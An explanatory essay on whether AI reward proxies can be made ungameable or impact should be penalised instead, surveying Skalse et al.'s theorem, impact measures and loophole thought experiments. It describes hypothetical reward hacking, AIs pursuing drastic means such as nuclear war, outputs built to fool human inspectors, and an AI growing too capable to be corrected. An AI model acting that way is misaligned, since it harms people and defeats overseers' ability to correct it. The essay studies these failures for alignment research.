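# Can an AI's goal be made impossible to game, or should its impact be limited instead?

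## Two proposals: a goal that cannot be gamed, and a penalty on side effects

AI safety researchers often use the example of a robot and a vase to explain how hard it is to give a machine a goal. The robot has to fetch a box from the far side of a room as quickly as it can, and a vase of water stands on the shortest route. The goal covers only the box and the time taken, so a robot that pursues it well will knock the vase over.

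Research on such cases has produced two proposals. The first is to write or learn a goal that an agent can pursue with any amount of skill without ever leaving its designers worse off. The second assumes that the goal will contain mistakes and adds a penalty on side effects, which are changes an agent causes that its task did not call for.

Most of this work borrows its terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step the agent takes. More philosophical work speaks of a utility function, which gives a number to every possible outcome or history, and which the agent tries to make as high as possible; the total reward over time plays the same part. A policy is a complete rule for how the agent acts in every situation, possibly with chance involved.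 Since luck affects any single run, researchers compare policies by expected return, the average total reward a policy would collect:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less.

The true reward is what the designers want, and the proxy is the imperfect version of it that the agent gets. Proxies are common outside AI too. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* mentions test scores as a proxy for education and step counts as one for health.

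An example with invented numbers shows how the vase gets broken. The robot earns 1 point for delivering the box and loses 0.01 points for each step, with no discounting. The route through the vase takes 10 steps, the route around it takes 14, and a robot that dawdles takes 30. The designers would give up 0.5 points to keep the vase.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy that omits the vase | Proxy that charges 0.1 for the vase |
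|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Around it, briskly | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Around it, slowly | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

An agent that maximises the proxy without the vase gains 0.04 on its own score and costs the designers 0.46.

### What "ungameable" can mean

The strict sense comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is gameable (they say "hackable") if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. In symbols, there are two policies π and π′ such that

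J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

The proxy is ungameable if no such pair exists. A change can still raise an ungameable proxy without changing the true reward.

The looser sense requires only that the proxy's best policy be acceptable. The last column of the table shows how much the two senses differ. The proxy that subtracts 0.1 for breaking the vase passes the loose test because its best policy is the brisk detour, which is exactly what the designers want. But it fails the strict test, because switching from the slow detour to the path through the vase raises the proxy reward from 0.70 to 0.80 while the true reward drops from 0.70 to 0.40.

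Whether that failure matters depends on how training goes. Training produces one policy after another and may stop well short of the best one. Skalse and colleagues chose the strict definition because they did not want to assume that an agent finds the optimum or takes any particular path towards it. As a result, a proxy can fail the definition because of a bad step that no actual training run would ever take. A constant reward function meets the definition, since every policy scores the same under it, but it gives the agent no guidance. They proved that when all policies count, including those that use chance, the only other proxies that meet the definition are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does (leaving aside the case where the true reward is itself constant).

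The loose standard is much easier to meet, at least in theory. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Leike and others that, for any desired behaviour, some reward function makes it optimal. Knowing that such a function exists is of limited help to designers who cannot yet describe the behaviour they want.

"Acceptable" also needs a threshold, and Laidlaw and colleagues supplied one in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the way people do the job now. They count a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. So when one author writes that a reward function cannot be hacked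 and another writes that every reward function can be, they may be using different definitions rather than disagreeing.

### Living with a flawed goal

*Correlated Proxies* also observes that proxies for complex tasks are nearly always wrong somewhere. Supporters of an impact penalty start from there. They leave the faulty goal in place and have the agent maximise

task reward − λ × impact.

An impact measure is a formula for how much an action changes the world or what can be achieved in it. Every impact measure needs a baseline, the situation that the agent's effects are compared with, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The penalty weight is written λ.

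Suppose that breaking the vase counts as 1 unit of impact and walking counts as none. The path through the vase now scores 0.90 − λ and the brisk detour still scores 0.86, so the robot takes the detour if λ is above 0.04. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare the vase with a second case, in which a robot has to make an omelette and must break eggs, which is also irreversible. A flat ban on irreversible acts would rule out omelettes, however much anyone wanted one. With a penalty, if the omelette earns 1 point and breaking the eggs also counts as 1 unit, the omelette is still worth making at any λ below 1. In this toy example, any λ between 0.04 and 1 therefore gives the right answer in both cases, without a specific rule about vases or eggs.

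The main argument for penalizing side effects is that designers may not be able to list every possible disruption in advance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard statement of this problem. If designers worry that a robot will break a vase, they can penalize it for doing so, but it might also short out a socket or damage a wall. An agent whose goal covers only one aspect of a large environment is implicitly indifferent to the rest, and may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage at its task. The designers should have written something closer to "do the task, subject to common sense". The paper also argues that side effects are likely to be bad on average, because the present state of things may partly reflect what people prefer and a disturbance tends to move away from it.

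The list of exceptions gets longer for very capable systems. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider an AI whose goal is to filter spam from one email account. A weak system would sort messages, but a powerful one could also achieve the goal by shutting down the internet. Designers can add clauses against killing people, then against imprisoning them, then against making them unhappy, but they will need more each time the AI becomes more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein would rather limit the AI's effect on the world as a whole, so that a simple or even dangerous goal leads to a few filtered messages and little else. *Low impact*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, suggests that "have fewer side effects" may have a simple core that a system could learn from a manageable amount of training, whereas a list of bad effects would involve all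 the complications of human values.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes goal-setting as a repeated game in which designers supply a reward function, the agent acts on it, and the designers correct it. The designers can easily correct a factory robot that goes to the wrong place, but no later correction will undo the damage if it wrecks expensive machinery. An agent that avoids large effects therefore keeps later corrections useful, even when nobody knew in advance what would need correcting. On this view, λ loosely expresses how wrong the designers think their reward function might be.

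A penalty alone does not cap an agent's impact, because an agent with enough to gain will accept the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore put an upper bound on what the task can be worth. A comment under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, an earlier post by Armstrong, gives the arithmetic. Suppose the task is worth between 0 and 1, the penalty is λ times the expected impact, and doing nothing has no impact. Doing nothing then scores at least 0, while a plan with expected impact above 1/λ scores less than 0 whatever it achieves, so the agent never chooses it. This caps only impact as the formula measures it, and does not limit any harm the formula misses. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether anyone can define impact without first saying what people value.

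An impact penalty also does not fix a flawed goal. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, and games that reward by closing its eyes. Closing its eyes disturbs nothing, so the penalty would not stop it, and the office would stay dirty.

### How the two lines of work developed

The search for safe utility functions began with thought experiments. *The Friendly AI Game*, a 2011 post on the discussion site LessWrong, set up a contest in which one reader proposes a utility function, as exactly as possible, and others explain how a superhuman AI with that function would do something hideous. The post suggested that the game might be fun, might convince people that the problem is hard, and might just possibly produce a function that held up. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, tested established moral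 theories in much the same way. They concluded that human values are complex and difficult to specify, and recommended work on ideal preference theories, which define what is good by what people would want if they were better informed and had thought it through.

Armstrong published *The mathematics of reduced impact* in 2012 as a request for help. His example was an AI that values paperclips only up to a thousand and is penalized for making the future differ from one in which it never existed. His paper with Levinstein developed from this idea and is dated 2015, though later authors usually cite it as 2017.

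*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had meanwhile moved the subject into mainstream machine learning. Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted problems that people could study by experiment. They listed side effects and reward hacking as two separate ways an objective can be wrong. For side effects, they suggested an "impact regularizer" and proposed testing it in a toy world with a block to move and many vases in the way.

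Two such measures followed in 2018. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind introduced relative reachability, which counts how many situations have become harder to reach than under the baseline. Alexander Turner proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises changes in how well the agent could achieve a set of other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested it in the 2019 paper. The formal definition of a gameable proxy came only in 2022, more than a decade after the contest on LessWrong. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a penalty of the same form as AUP's to language-model agents.

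### What each kind of evidence can settle

A thought experiment can rule out a particular goal by exposing one convincing loophole, but it cannot show that every goal has one. *Chaining the evil genie*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the usual exchange, in which someone proposes a goal, a critic finds a fatal loophole, the proposer adds a constraint, and the critic finds another loophole. The essay accepts this as a good argument that most advanced AI would be misaligned, but not as proof that designing a safe goal is impossible or even difficult. Whether a loophole matters may also depend on the kind of AI imagined. Muehlhauser and Helm test moral theories with a genie that has unprecedented power and takes every instruction literally, and a loophole that requires both traits may not be dangerous in a weaker system.

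A proof can cover every goal or every policy at once, but it depends heavily on its definitions. Proving that some harmful change of policy exists does not show that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues write that their conservative definitions weaken the practical conclusion, and they leave open whether a gameable proxy might be safe with high probability or under limited optimisation.

Researchers who build a simulated world know the true reward and can hide it from the agent, so they can measure exactly what an impact penalty does. Turner and colleagues, for example, gave their agents 1 point for finishing a task and recorded a hidden penalty of 2 whenever the side effect occurred. But a world of a few dozen squares is an easy test, so failure there is much stronger evidence against a measure than success is for it. Krakovna and colleagues call avoiding the bad behaviours in their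 small environments a "bare minimum" and do not present their method as a complete solution.

Incidents show that a failure happens in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite a well-known one, in which a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups and ignored the course. It is hard to estimate a failure rate from such cases because people write up the failures and not the uneventful runs. An incident in a system without an impact penalty also shows what a penalty would have had to prevent, but doesn't show that it would have worked. Controlled tests on language-model agents help because researchers can rerun the same task with one thing changed.

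Whether a line of research is worth pursuing is mostly a matter of judgement. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, a 2019 discussion, opens with a note by Oliver Habryka on a grant to Turner. Habryka thought work on impact measures was very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment, and reported that other researchers he had talked to agreed. He endorsed the way Turner worked but not the research direction. Such an opinion is hard to weigh without knowing the reasons for it. Habryka might have thought that nobody would find a measure that works, or that a working measure would not help much. Experiments can help assess the first reason but provide little evidence about the second.

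## Thought experiments that look for loopholes in proposed goals

*The Friendly AI Game* grew out of a suggestion at a London meet-up that an AI might be safe if it cared only about a small geographical area. Someone replied that such an AI would probably turn the rest of the universe into a factory for improving that area. The post invited readers to propose other goals to be checked for loopholes in the same way, and it drew 178 comments.

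### Three proposals from the game

One reader proposed an oracle, an AI whose only goal is to answer yes-or-no questions correctly. In the first reply, somebody asks it a hard question and it converts the solar system into computing hardware to work out the answer. In another, it alters people so that they ask easy questions as fast as possible. The first loophole exists if the goal is to get each answer right, whatever that takes, and the second if the goal is to maximize the number of right answers. The proposal didn't specify which, and on either reading the AI has a use for everything within its reach. In a further reply, a villain asks the oracle how to destroy the world. That danger is real, but it isn't a loophole in the goal, because an oracle that worked exactly as intended would also pose it.

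A commenter named Alexandros suggested the rule "Don't do anything your designer wouldn't approve of". The AI would contain an emulation of its designer and submit every plan to it for approval. The best objection is that a plan could consist of ten thousand tiny changes, each harmless alone, some of which add up to a catastrophe. No human mind could read the full list of consequences, so the AI would have to summarise it, and an AI that knows which details matter morally would not need the oversight. Another commenter replied that a waitress who mentions that the ice cream contains peanuts doesn't know whether her customer minds, but she knows enough to ask. This weakens the objection, but the waitress already knows that allergies exist. An AI would need a similar sense of what people might care about, and the proposal does not supply one.

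Dorikka, another commenter, suggested a goal with a ceiling, which was to deposit $100 in a certain bank account and then shut down. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an ordinary deposit that works 99.9% of the time has an expected utility of 0.999. Nick Tarleton, who credited the idea to Carl Shulman, replied that the AI might add another 0.099 percentage points to its chance of success by using nanotechnology, or by starting a nuclear war to distract anyone who might get in its way. That plan has an expected utility of 0.99999, so the AI would choose it. Even when the value of success is capped, the AI can always try to make success slightly more likely.

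Dorikka answered that hacking one bank after another would be a surer method than a war. That may well be true, but the loophole works with any drastic measure that adds any certainty. An impact penalty would block this particular trade if λ times the impact of the war exceeded 0.00099.

### Patches and constraints

The game's author worried that it might make people think a long enough list of special cases would solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *Nearest unblocked strategy*, on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains why such a list might never be long enough.

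Its main example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for giving heroin. It then plans to use cocaine, and then to invent a drug that is not on their list. They penalise it for forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, and it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay people to do it, then to advertise heroin. After one more patch it goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem seems solved. It later discovers that it could make human brains produce their own opiates, but by then it is too capable for anyone to edit it against its will.

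For example, if heroin scores 100, cocaine 99 and telling jokes 20, a penalty of 100 on heroin makes the AI choose cocaine instead. Each patch removes the top plan but not the reason it scored highly.

According to Arbital, the problem should be expected only when the AI searches for whatever best meets its criterion, it has more options than anyone can list, and its designers lack a complete definition of what they value. The second condition doesn't hold in noughts and crosses, where a designer who bans the centre square can check that no other square is nearly the same. The article suggests letting the AI use only kinds of plan that people have approved. In a comment, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that adding penalties to a flawed goal looks doomed. He took this as a reason not to build systems that maximise an explicitly defined goal, and doubted that reasonable people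 would try.

Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, proposed treating each patch as evidence about what else might matter. His robot loses 1 point per turn until it reaches a flag. If its designers add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby, it avoids the baby and crushes the vases. Armstrong would have it learn instead that the baby is one example of things to avoid. Faced with unfamiliar objects, it assumes that people value about one in six of them, at a tenth of the value of a baby. Its best route takes 9 turns and crushes two objects, for an expected score of

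−9 − 10 × (2/6) ≈ −12.3.

People may still underestimate how many things they care about. In Armstrong's example, they first guess that one object in twelve matters, raise this to one in nine and then one in six, and stop there, but the true figure is one in three. The robot notices that every correction was upward, raises the estimate to one in three itself, and then risks only a single object.

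This works because the robot already has a number for the share of objects that matter and only needs to adjust it. Wei Dai asked how an AI would learn that it was wrong about a kind of value if its designers had not made it uncertain about that kind. He also objected that an AI with a permanently fuzzy goal could waste vast resources on things nobody values unless people could shut it down, in which case safety would depend mostly on the shutdown. Armstrong conceded that the general version was "aspirational" and described the idea as closer to a design for low-impact agents.

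The Effective Altruism Forum essay on evil genies defends constraints by considering how hard each loophole would be to exploit, even if critics keep finding new ones. Taking over the world involves steps that making paperclips does not, such as disabling armies, and designers can aim constraints at those steps. The essay's sample goal is to make at most a million paperclips, for under $10,000, within a year, without causing any death or shortening the lives of any group of people by more than ten years. An AI that hides for decades to gain strength will miss the deadline, and one that tries to subjugate billions of people will almost certainly kill somebody by accident. The essay concludes that early systems would probably be unable to get around all these constraints at once.

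That criticism is fair, because the game counts a loophole however difficult it is to use. But the essay's figures for how fast the risk falls, from 99% to 90% to 80%, are only illustrations. The ban on killing is also harder to write than it looks. In one version, the AI counts a death only if it estimates the probability at above 90%, so a plan with an 80% chance of killing someone would pass unless a separate running check on the AI's whole record caught it. If the designers set the threshold too low, the factory couldn't send out a delivery truck, because any trip carries a small risk of a fatal accident.

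The essay also recommends asking for success with, say, 99% probability rather than as much as possible. Under that goal, the bank deposit and the nuclear war score the same. The AI no longer has a reason to start the war, but it has no reason to avoid it either, unless the designers also penalize effort or impact. A reader objected that an AI with a one-minute time limit would be bad at long-term planning. The author replied that even a hundred-year limit would greatly reduce what the AI could gain from a takeover. That is true, but a hundred years is also long enough for the AI to hide and gain strength, which the one-year deadline was meant to prevent.

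### Searches that find futures that only look good

Having people inspect the results may not help either, as Armstrong argued in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). He imagines an evil AI that can act only by designing future worlds and showing them to human inspectors. Because the inspectors' checks are far simpler than a whole universe, the AI could design a world that passes every check but hides enormous suffering. Armstrong calls this a siren world.

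The evil AI serves only to show that such worlds are possible. If they are, an unrestricted search through all possible futures will eventually find them, even without malice. It will also find what he calls marketing worlds, in which everything serves to impress the inspectors. A truly good world will rarely score as high, because happy people don't spend their time trying to show an observer that they are happy. Adding more checks doesn't solve this, since the search then favours worlds that pass those too.

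Armstrong proposes searching less hard. People could pick at random among the worlds they would judge good enough. Or they could consider 25 yes-or-no decisions about the real future and choose the best of the 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) possible worlds that result. He thinks a set this small is unlikely to include a marketing world, provided none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that optimises for passing inspection.

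The remedy relies on siren and marketing worlds being rare among acceptable worlds. This is plausible, but nobody has a way of counting them. One commenter objected that nobody can search through whole universes. Armstrong replied that a similar problem arises when people ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, glance at the result and approve it. That situation is much more ordinary, and the emulated designer in the game would face it constantly.

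### Faults in the machine that computes the goal

Even if somebody wrote a perfect utility function, the AI would maximise whatever number its computer returned, and hardware has faults. *Hardware Bit-Flipping Attack* (2015), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, describes a fault known as Rowhammer. A program that repeatedly accesses one row of memory can make charge leak into the next row, turning ones into zeros or zeros into ones. Google researchers used this to gain control of parts of a computer that their program was not supposed to reach.

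Suppose every future should score between 0 and 1, but the description of one strange future triggers such a fault and gets a score of 999,999,999. A program that scores every plan and picks the highest will choose the plan that leads to that future, even though it has changed none of its own code and the mathematical definition of its goal is still correct.

One reply is that the agent has a reason to repair the fault. Before it comes across the strange future, it can consider the general possibility that a memory error will mislead it. Thinking about this doesn't trigger the error, so the agent correctly gives the possibility a low score and starts checking its hardware. But this helps only if the agent considers the general problem before its search reaches the bad input. Greater intelligence would speed up both, so it is hard to say which would come first without knowing the agent's design.

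Perhaps a better reply is that a search guided only by scores has no way to target hardware faults. The Google researchers knew how the memory worked and put a lot of effort into attacking it. Rowhammer is therefore good evidence that exploitable faults exist, but much weaker evidence that an optimiser would find one by chance.

A similar case came up in *The Friendly AI Game*, where a cosmic ray disturbs a simulated world and the AI inside works out that a larger world exists. One commenter suggested computing everything twice and stopping if the results differ. This would catch random errors, but two identical machines might make the same mistake if the input causes it, so the designers would want machines built differently. Another commenter remarked that unreliable hardware is a problem for all AIs. That includes an AI with an impact penalty, because a computer has to calculate the penalty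 too.

### Goals that a system learns

All these stories assume that designers write down a goal and an AI then maximises it. Beren Millidge, in *AGI will have learnt utility functions* (2022), argues that this is probably impossible for almost any goal people care about. He considers an AI meant to maximise the number of paperclips. If its utility function takes what the AI currently sees as input, the AI will stare at paperclips and lose utility whenever it looks away to make more, and any new sensor will break the function. If the input is the AI's internal picture of the world, the designers need to know in advance how a future superintelligence will represent paperclips, and the function may fail when the AI learns something that changes the picture. Millidge concludes that advanced systems will have to learn their utility functions from examples, although he says he can't prove this.

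He thinks people could correct a learnt goal after deployment by supplying more data. He also expects the goal to generalise about as well as the system's other abilities, because the same kind of neural network learns both. He points out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had a decent grasp of common-sense morality.

The reply answers the part of the loophole stories in which a genie knows only the literal wording of its instructions, but the AI still searches for high scores. Millidge himself writes that a planner acts as an adversary to an imperfect learnt reward model, because it is often easier to push the model into unfamiliar situations where it wrongly predicts high reward than to do the task. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* similarly describes optimising against a learnt reward model as a shift away from the data that the model learnt from. These unfamiliar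 situations are marketing worlds that mislead a neural network instead of human inspectors.

Millidge expects an AI that exploits its reward model in this way to overfit to noise and act incoherently rather than pursue a coherent alien goal. That might make a planned takeover less likely, but an incoherent system in charge of something important could still do a great deal of damage.

### From many loopholes to a general claim

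Muehlhauser and Helm call their examples "intuition pumps" and compare them with the counterexamples philosophers have found to definitions of knowledge. Many philosophers since Plato had defined knowledge as justified true belief, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases that fit this definition and that most people would not call knowledge. Each new definition since then has met new counterexamples. Moral theories have met counterexamples too. An AI that maximised pleasure might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience, and one that minimised suffering might painlessly kill everyone.

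A long run of loopholes is inductive evidence that the next proposal will fail too, but the strength of that evidence depends on which proposals people have tried. Many proposals in the game were a few lines long, and critics could assume an AI of almost unlimited power. Yudkowsky had already complained in *Fake Utility Functions* that people offer solutions to this extremely hard problem extremely fast, often with one very simple utility function. The record is therefore strong evidence against short, quick answers but weaker evidence about what years of careful work might produce. Surviving the game would not prove much either, and the game's author refused in advance to endorse building an AI with any goal that survived.

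In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) tried to replace this induction with a proof. He drew on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. A simplified version of the philosopher Derek Parfit's "mere addition paradox" shows the kind of result he used.

| World | People and their welfare |
|---|---|
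| A | 1 million people at 100 |
| A+ | The same people at 101, plus 1 million others at 10 |
| B | 2 million people at 60 |

World A+ seems better than world A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living. World B seems better than A+, because its average and total welfare are higher and it is more equal. But many people also think A is better than B, since everyone in A lives so much better. These three judgements form a cycle, so no utility function can satisfy them all by giving each world one number. Anyone who keeps the first two judgements and repeats the steps arrives at Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

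The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved stronger results. The one Eckersley uses shows that any complete ranking of populations implies at least one of six conclusions that most people find very hard to accept. Learning the function from human judgements does not avoid this problem, because a learnt function also produces a single ranking.

Eckersley proposes instead giving AI systems uncertain objectives, such as a probability distribution over several rankings. The theorem then sets a minimum amount of uncertainty. If n judgements can't all hold, every ranking breaks at least one of them. Their probabilities of being broken must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one judgement has a probability of 1/n or more of being broken. In the example above, that probability is at least one-third for one of the three judgements.

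The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't support a conclusion as broad as "no single objective function." The theorem shows that every complete ranking clashes with a strong intuition somewhere. It doesn't show that the clash would be catastrophic or that it would occur in a choice the AI faces. Some philosophers also accept the repugnant conclusion. The argument matters most for an AI whose decisions affect how many people will live and how well. A robot that fetches boxes never has to compare populations. A separate theorem about policies and rewards, from Skalse and colleagues, addresses whether its proxy can be gamed.

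## Proofs about whether a proxy can be ungameable

Designers usually can't leave fine distinctions between roughly equivalent outcomes out of a proxy without making it gameable. Skalse and colleagues prove this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, another version of their paper, although they write that ignoring such distinctions should intuitively be possible.

### A robot that cleans three rooms

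Skalse and colleagues start with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A reward function gives each room a value, and the robot's score is the total value of the rooms it cleans. If the values are [1, 2, 3], cleaning the attic and the kitchen scores 4. The robot either cleans a room or leaves it, so it has eight possible policies.

Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the designers forget the kitchen, which makes the proxy [1, 1, 0]. This proxy is ungameable because any switch that raises it gains at least one room worth 1 and loses at most the kitchen, which is also worth 1, so the true reward never falls. For example, if a robot switches from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises from 0 to 1 and the true reward stays at 1.

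If the designers forget the bedroom as well, the proxy is [1, 0, 0] and the robot can game it. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 on this proxy and 2 on the true reward. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both.

The designers might instead value every room equally, using the proxy [1, 1, 1], which counts clean rooms. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], this is safe because cleaning more rooms is always better. Even the least valuable pair of rooms is worth 2.5, while the most valuable single room is worth 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is gameable, since a robot that switches from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the other two rooms raises its count from 1 to 2 but lowers the true reward from 3 to 2.5.

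Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that designers can omit details as long as the omitted details together matter less than any one detail they include. The rule can fail. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.1 and the kitchen 0.5, and the proxy omits only the kitchen. Cleaning only the bedroom then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the attic and the kitchen (1.1 against 1), but lower on the true reward (1.1 against 1.5). In an appendix, Skalse and colleagues say that they see no simple rule for which details can be omitted, and that designers seem to have to check every pair of policies. There are 28 pairs with three rooms and about 550 billion with twenty.

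Two safe shortcuts can also combine into an unsafe one. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is ungameable when the true reward is [1, 1, 1], and [1, 1, 1] is ungameable when the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2]. But [1, 1, 0] is gameable when the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], because switching from the kitchen to the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

### Letting the robot use chance

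So far the robot has either cleaned a room or left it uncleaned. If it can also clean a room with some probability, even the proxy [1, 1, 0] is no longer safe when the true reward is [1, 1, 1].

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attic with probability 0.9, kitchen for certain | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Attic for certain, nothing else | 1 | 1 |

Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy by 0.1 but lowers the true reward by 0.9. Without chance, the smallest possible gain on the proxy was one whole room, which was just enough to make up for a dirty kitchen. Chance allows that gain to be arbitrarily small while the kitchen still goes from clean to dirty.

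The proxy that counts rooms fails in the same way when the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2]. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Cleaning the attic for certain and the bedroom with probability 0.1 scores higher on the proxy, at 1.1, but lower on the true reward, at 1.15.

Policies like these are not far-fetched, because many learning agents choose some of their actions at random in order to explore.

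### Why expected return leaves so little room

The definition of an ungameable proxy doesn't by itself rule out simplified proxies. Joar Skalse makes this point in a later summary of the work, also called *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*. He compares a function that always increases with one that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The second function loses the distinctions between negative numbers, but it never reverses the order of two numbers. A reward function can't simplify the ranking of policies in this way because of how expected return adds up.

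The calculation uses visit counts. A state is a situation the agent can be in, and the visit count of an action in a state is the number of times a policy can expect to take that action there, with later times counting for less. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a robot mops, rests, mops again and then switches off. Mopping has a visit count of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and resting has a visit count of 0.5. If mopping earns 4 and resting earns 1, the return is 4 × 1.25 + 1 × 0.5 = 5.5, which is the same as adding up the discounted rewards step by step. In general,

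J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, F(s, a) is the visit count of that action under policy π, and the sum runs over all states and actions. Return is therefore linear in the visit counts. If a policy's visit counts are halfway between those of two other policies, its return is also halfway between theirs, whatever the reward function.

Each policy corresponds to a point in space whose coordinates are its visit counts. Policies with the same return under a given reward lie on a flat sheet, so the true reward and the proxy each have a set of parallel sheets. If the two sets tilt differently, moving in some direction raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

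The cleaning robot's policy needs only three coordinates, the probabilities of cleaning each room. The switch in the table above adds 0.1 to the attic's probability and subtracts 1 from the kitchen's. A robot that cleans every room with probability 0.5 can make a hundredth of that change, moving to 0.501 for the attic and 0.49 for the kitchen. Its proxy score then rises from 1 to 1.001, while its true reward falls from 1.5 to 1.491. Any region of policies, however small, contains a reversal like this one if the probabilities can vary freely within it.

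### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to any environment with a finite number of states and actions, as long as the agent has at least two actions and can reach every state. It assumes nothing else about how the environment works, but it requires rewards to depend only on the current state and action.

The theorem also requires the policies under consideration to include an open set. An open set contains, around each of its policies, every policy whose action probabilities differ from that policy's by small enough amounts. The set of all policies meets this condition. If two reward functions are ungameable with respect to each other on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same score, then they rank all the policies in exactly the same order.

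The proof is easiest for agents that can remember the past. Suppose the proxy is ungameable and neither reward function is constant. Then some policy is best on both, and some other policy is worst on both. The agent can toss a weighted coin at the start, then follow the best policy throughout if it lands heads and the worst if it lands tails. As the chance of heads goes from 0 to 100%, both returns climb steadily from lowest to highest. Any other policy therefore has the same true return as one of these mixtures, and the same proxy return as one of them, possibly a different one.

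Suppose a policy matches the 70% mixture on the true reward but only the 50% mixture on the proxy. Switching from it to the 60% mixture would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, so the proxy would be gameable. If the proxy is ungameable, the two percentages must therefore be equal for every policy, so the two reward functions rank policies the same way.

An agent without memory can't use this trick, since it would forget how the coin landed. In a hallway, an agent that tosses a coin once at the start keeps walking in one direction, while one that tosses a coin at every step wanders back and forth.

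For agents like this, the proof relies on the contour sheets. Skalse and colleagues show that any two policies with the same true return must also have the same proxy return. The two policies may be far apart, so the proof shrinks the difference between their visit counts and moves it inside the open set. A separate lemma guarantees that real policies exist at these new points and at all the points close to them. The sheets of the two reward functions must coincide there, because otherwise some nearby policy would score higher on one and lower on the other. The shrunken difference lies along a sheet of the true reward, so it also lies along a sheet of the proxy. Since return is linear, the same is true of the full-sized difference, and the original two policies tie on the proxy. The argument also works in the other direction, so the two reward functions have exactly the same ties. Since there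 are no reversals either, they rank all policies identically.

### Looking only at some of the policies

The theorem still applies if we ignore policies that score badly on the proxy, on the grounds that training will not settle on them, because the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score contains an open set.

The robot with the proxy [1, 1, 0] shows how this happens. Its best possible proxy score is 2. If it always cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, and cleans the attic with probability 0.995, it scores 1.995 on the proxy and 2.995 on the true reward. If it then switches to always cleaning the attic and the bedroom but never the kitchen, its proxy score rises to 2 and its true reward falls to 2. Both policies are within 0.005 of the best proxy score.

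Requiring the agent to be nearly predictable doesn't help either. Both of these policies choose one particular set of rooms at least 99.5% of the time. According to Skalse's summary, the theorem also covers the set of all policies close to some base policy. Developers often keep a new policy close to one they already trust. This may well limit the damage, but it doesn't make the proxy ungameable.

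However, Skalse and colleagues prove that when only a finite number of policies count, as with the robot's original eight, there is an ungameable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Their proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite and stops at the first tie. For example, suppose the true reward is [1, 1.5, 3] and the kitchen's value slowly falls. The ranking stays the same until that value reaches 2.5, where cleaning the kitchen ties with cleaning the other two rooms. Below 2.5, their order reverses. The proxy [1, 1.5, 2.5] therefore has a tie that the true reward lacks, but no reversals.

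How far such a proxy can differ from the true reward depends on how many policies there are. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1], the proxy is [1, 1, k], and the robot can set its probabilities only in fixed steps. Working through the possible switches gives these limits on k.

| Probabilities the robot can use | Values of k that make the proxy ungameable |
|---|---|
| Only 0 and 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Steps of 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
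| Steps of 0.01 | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| Any probability | Exactly 1 |

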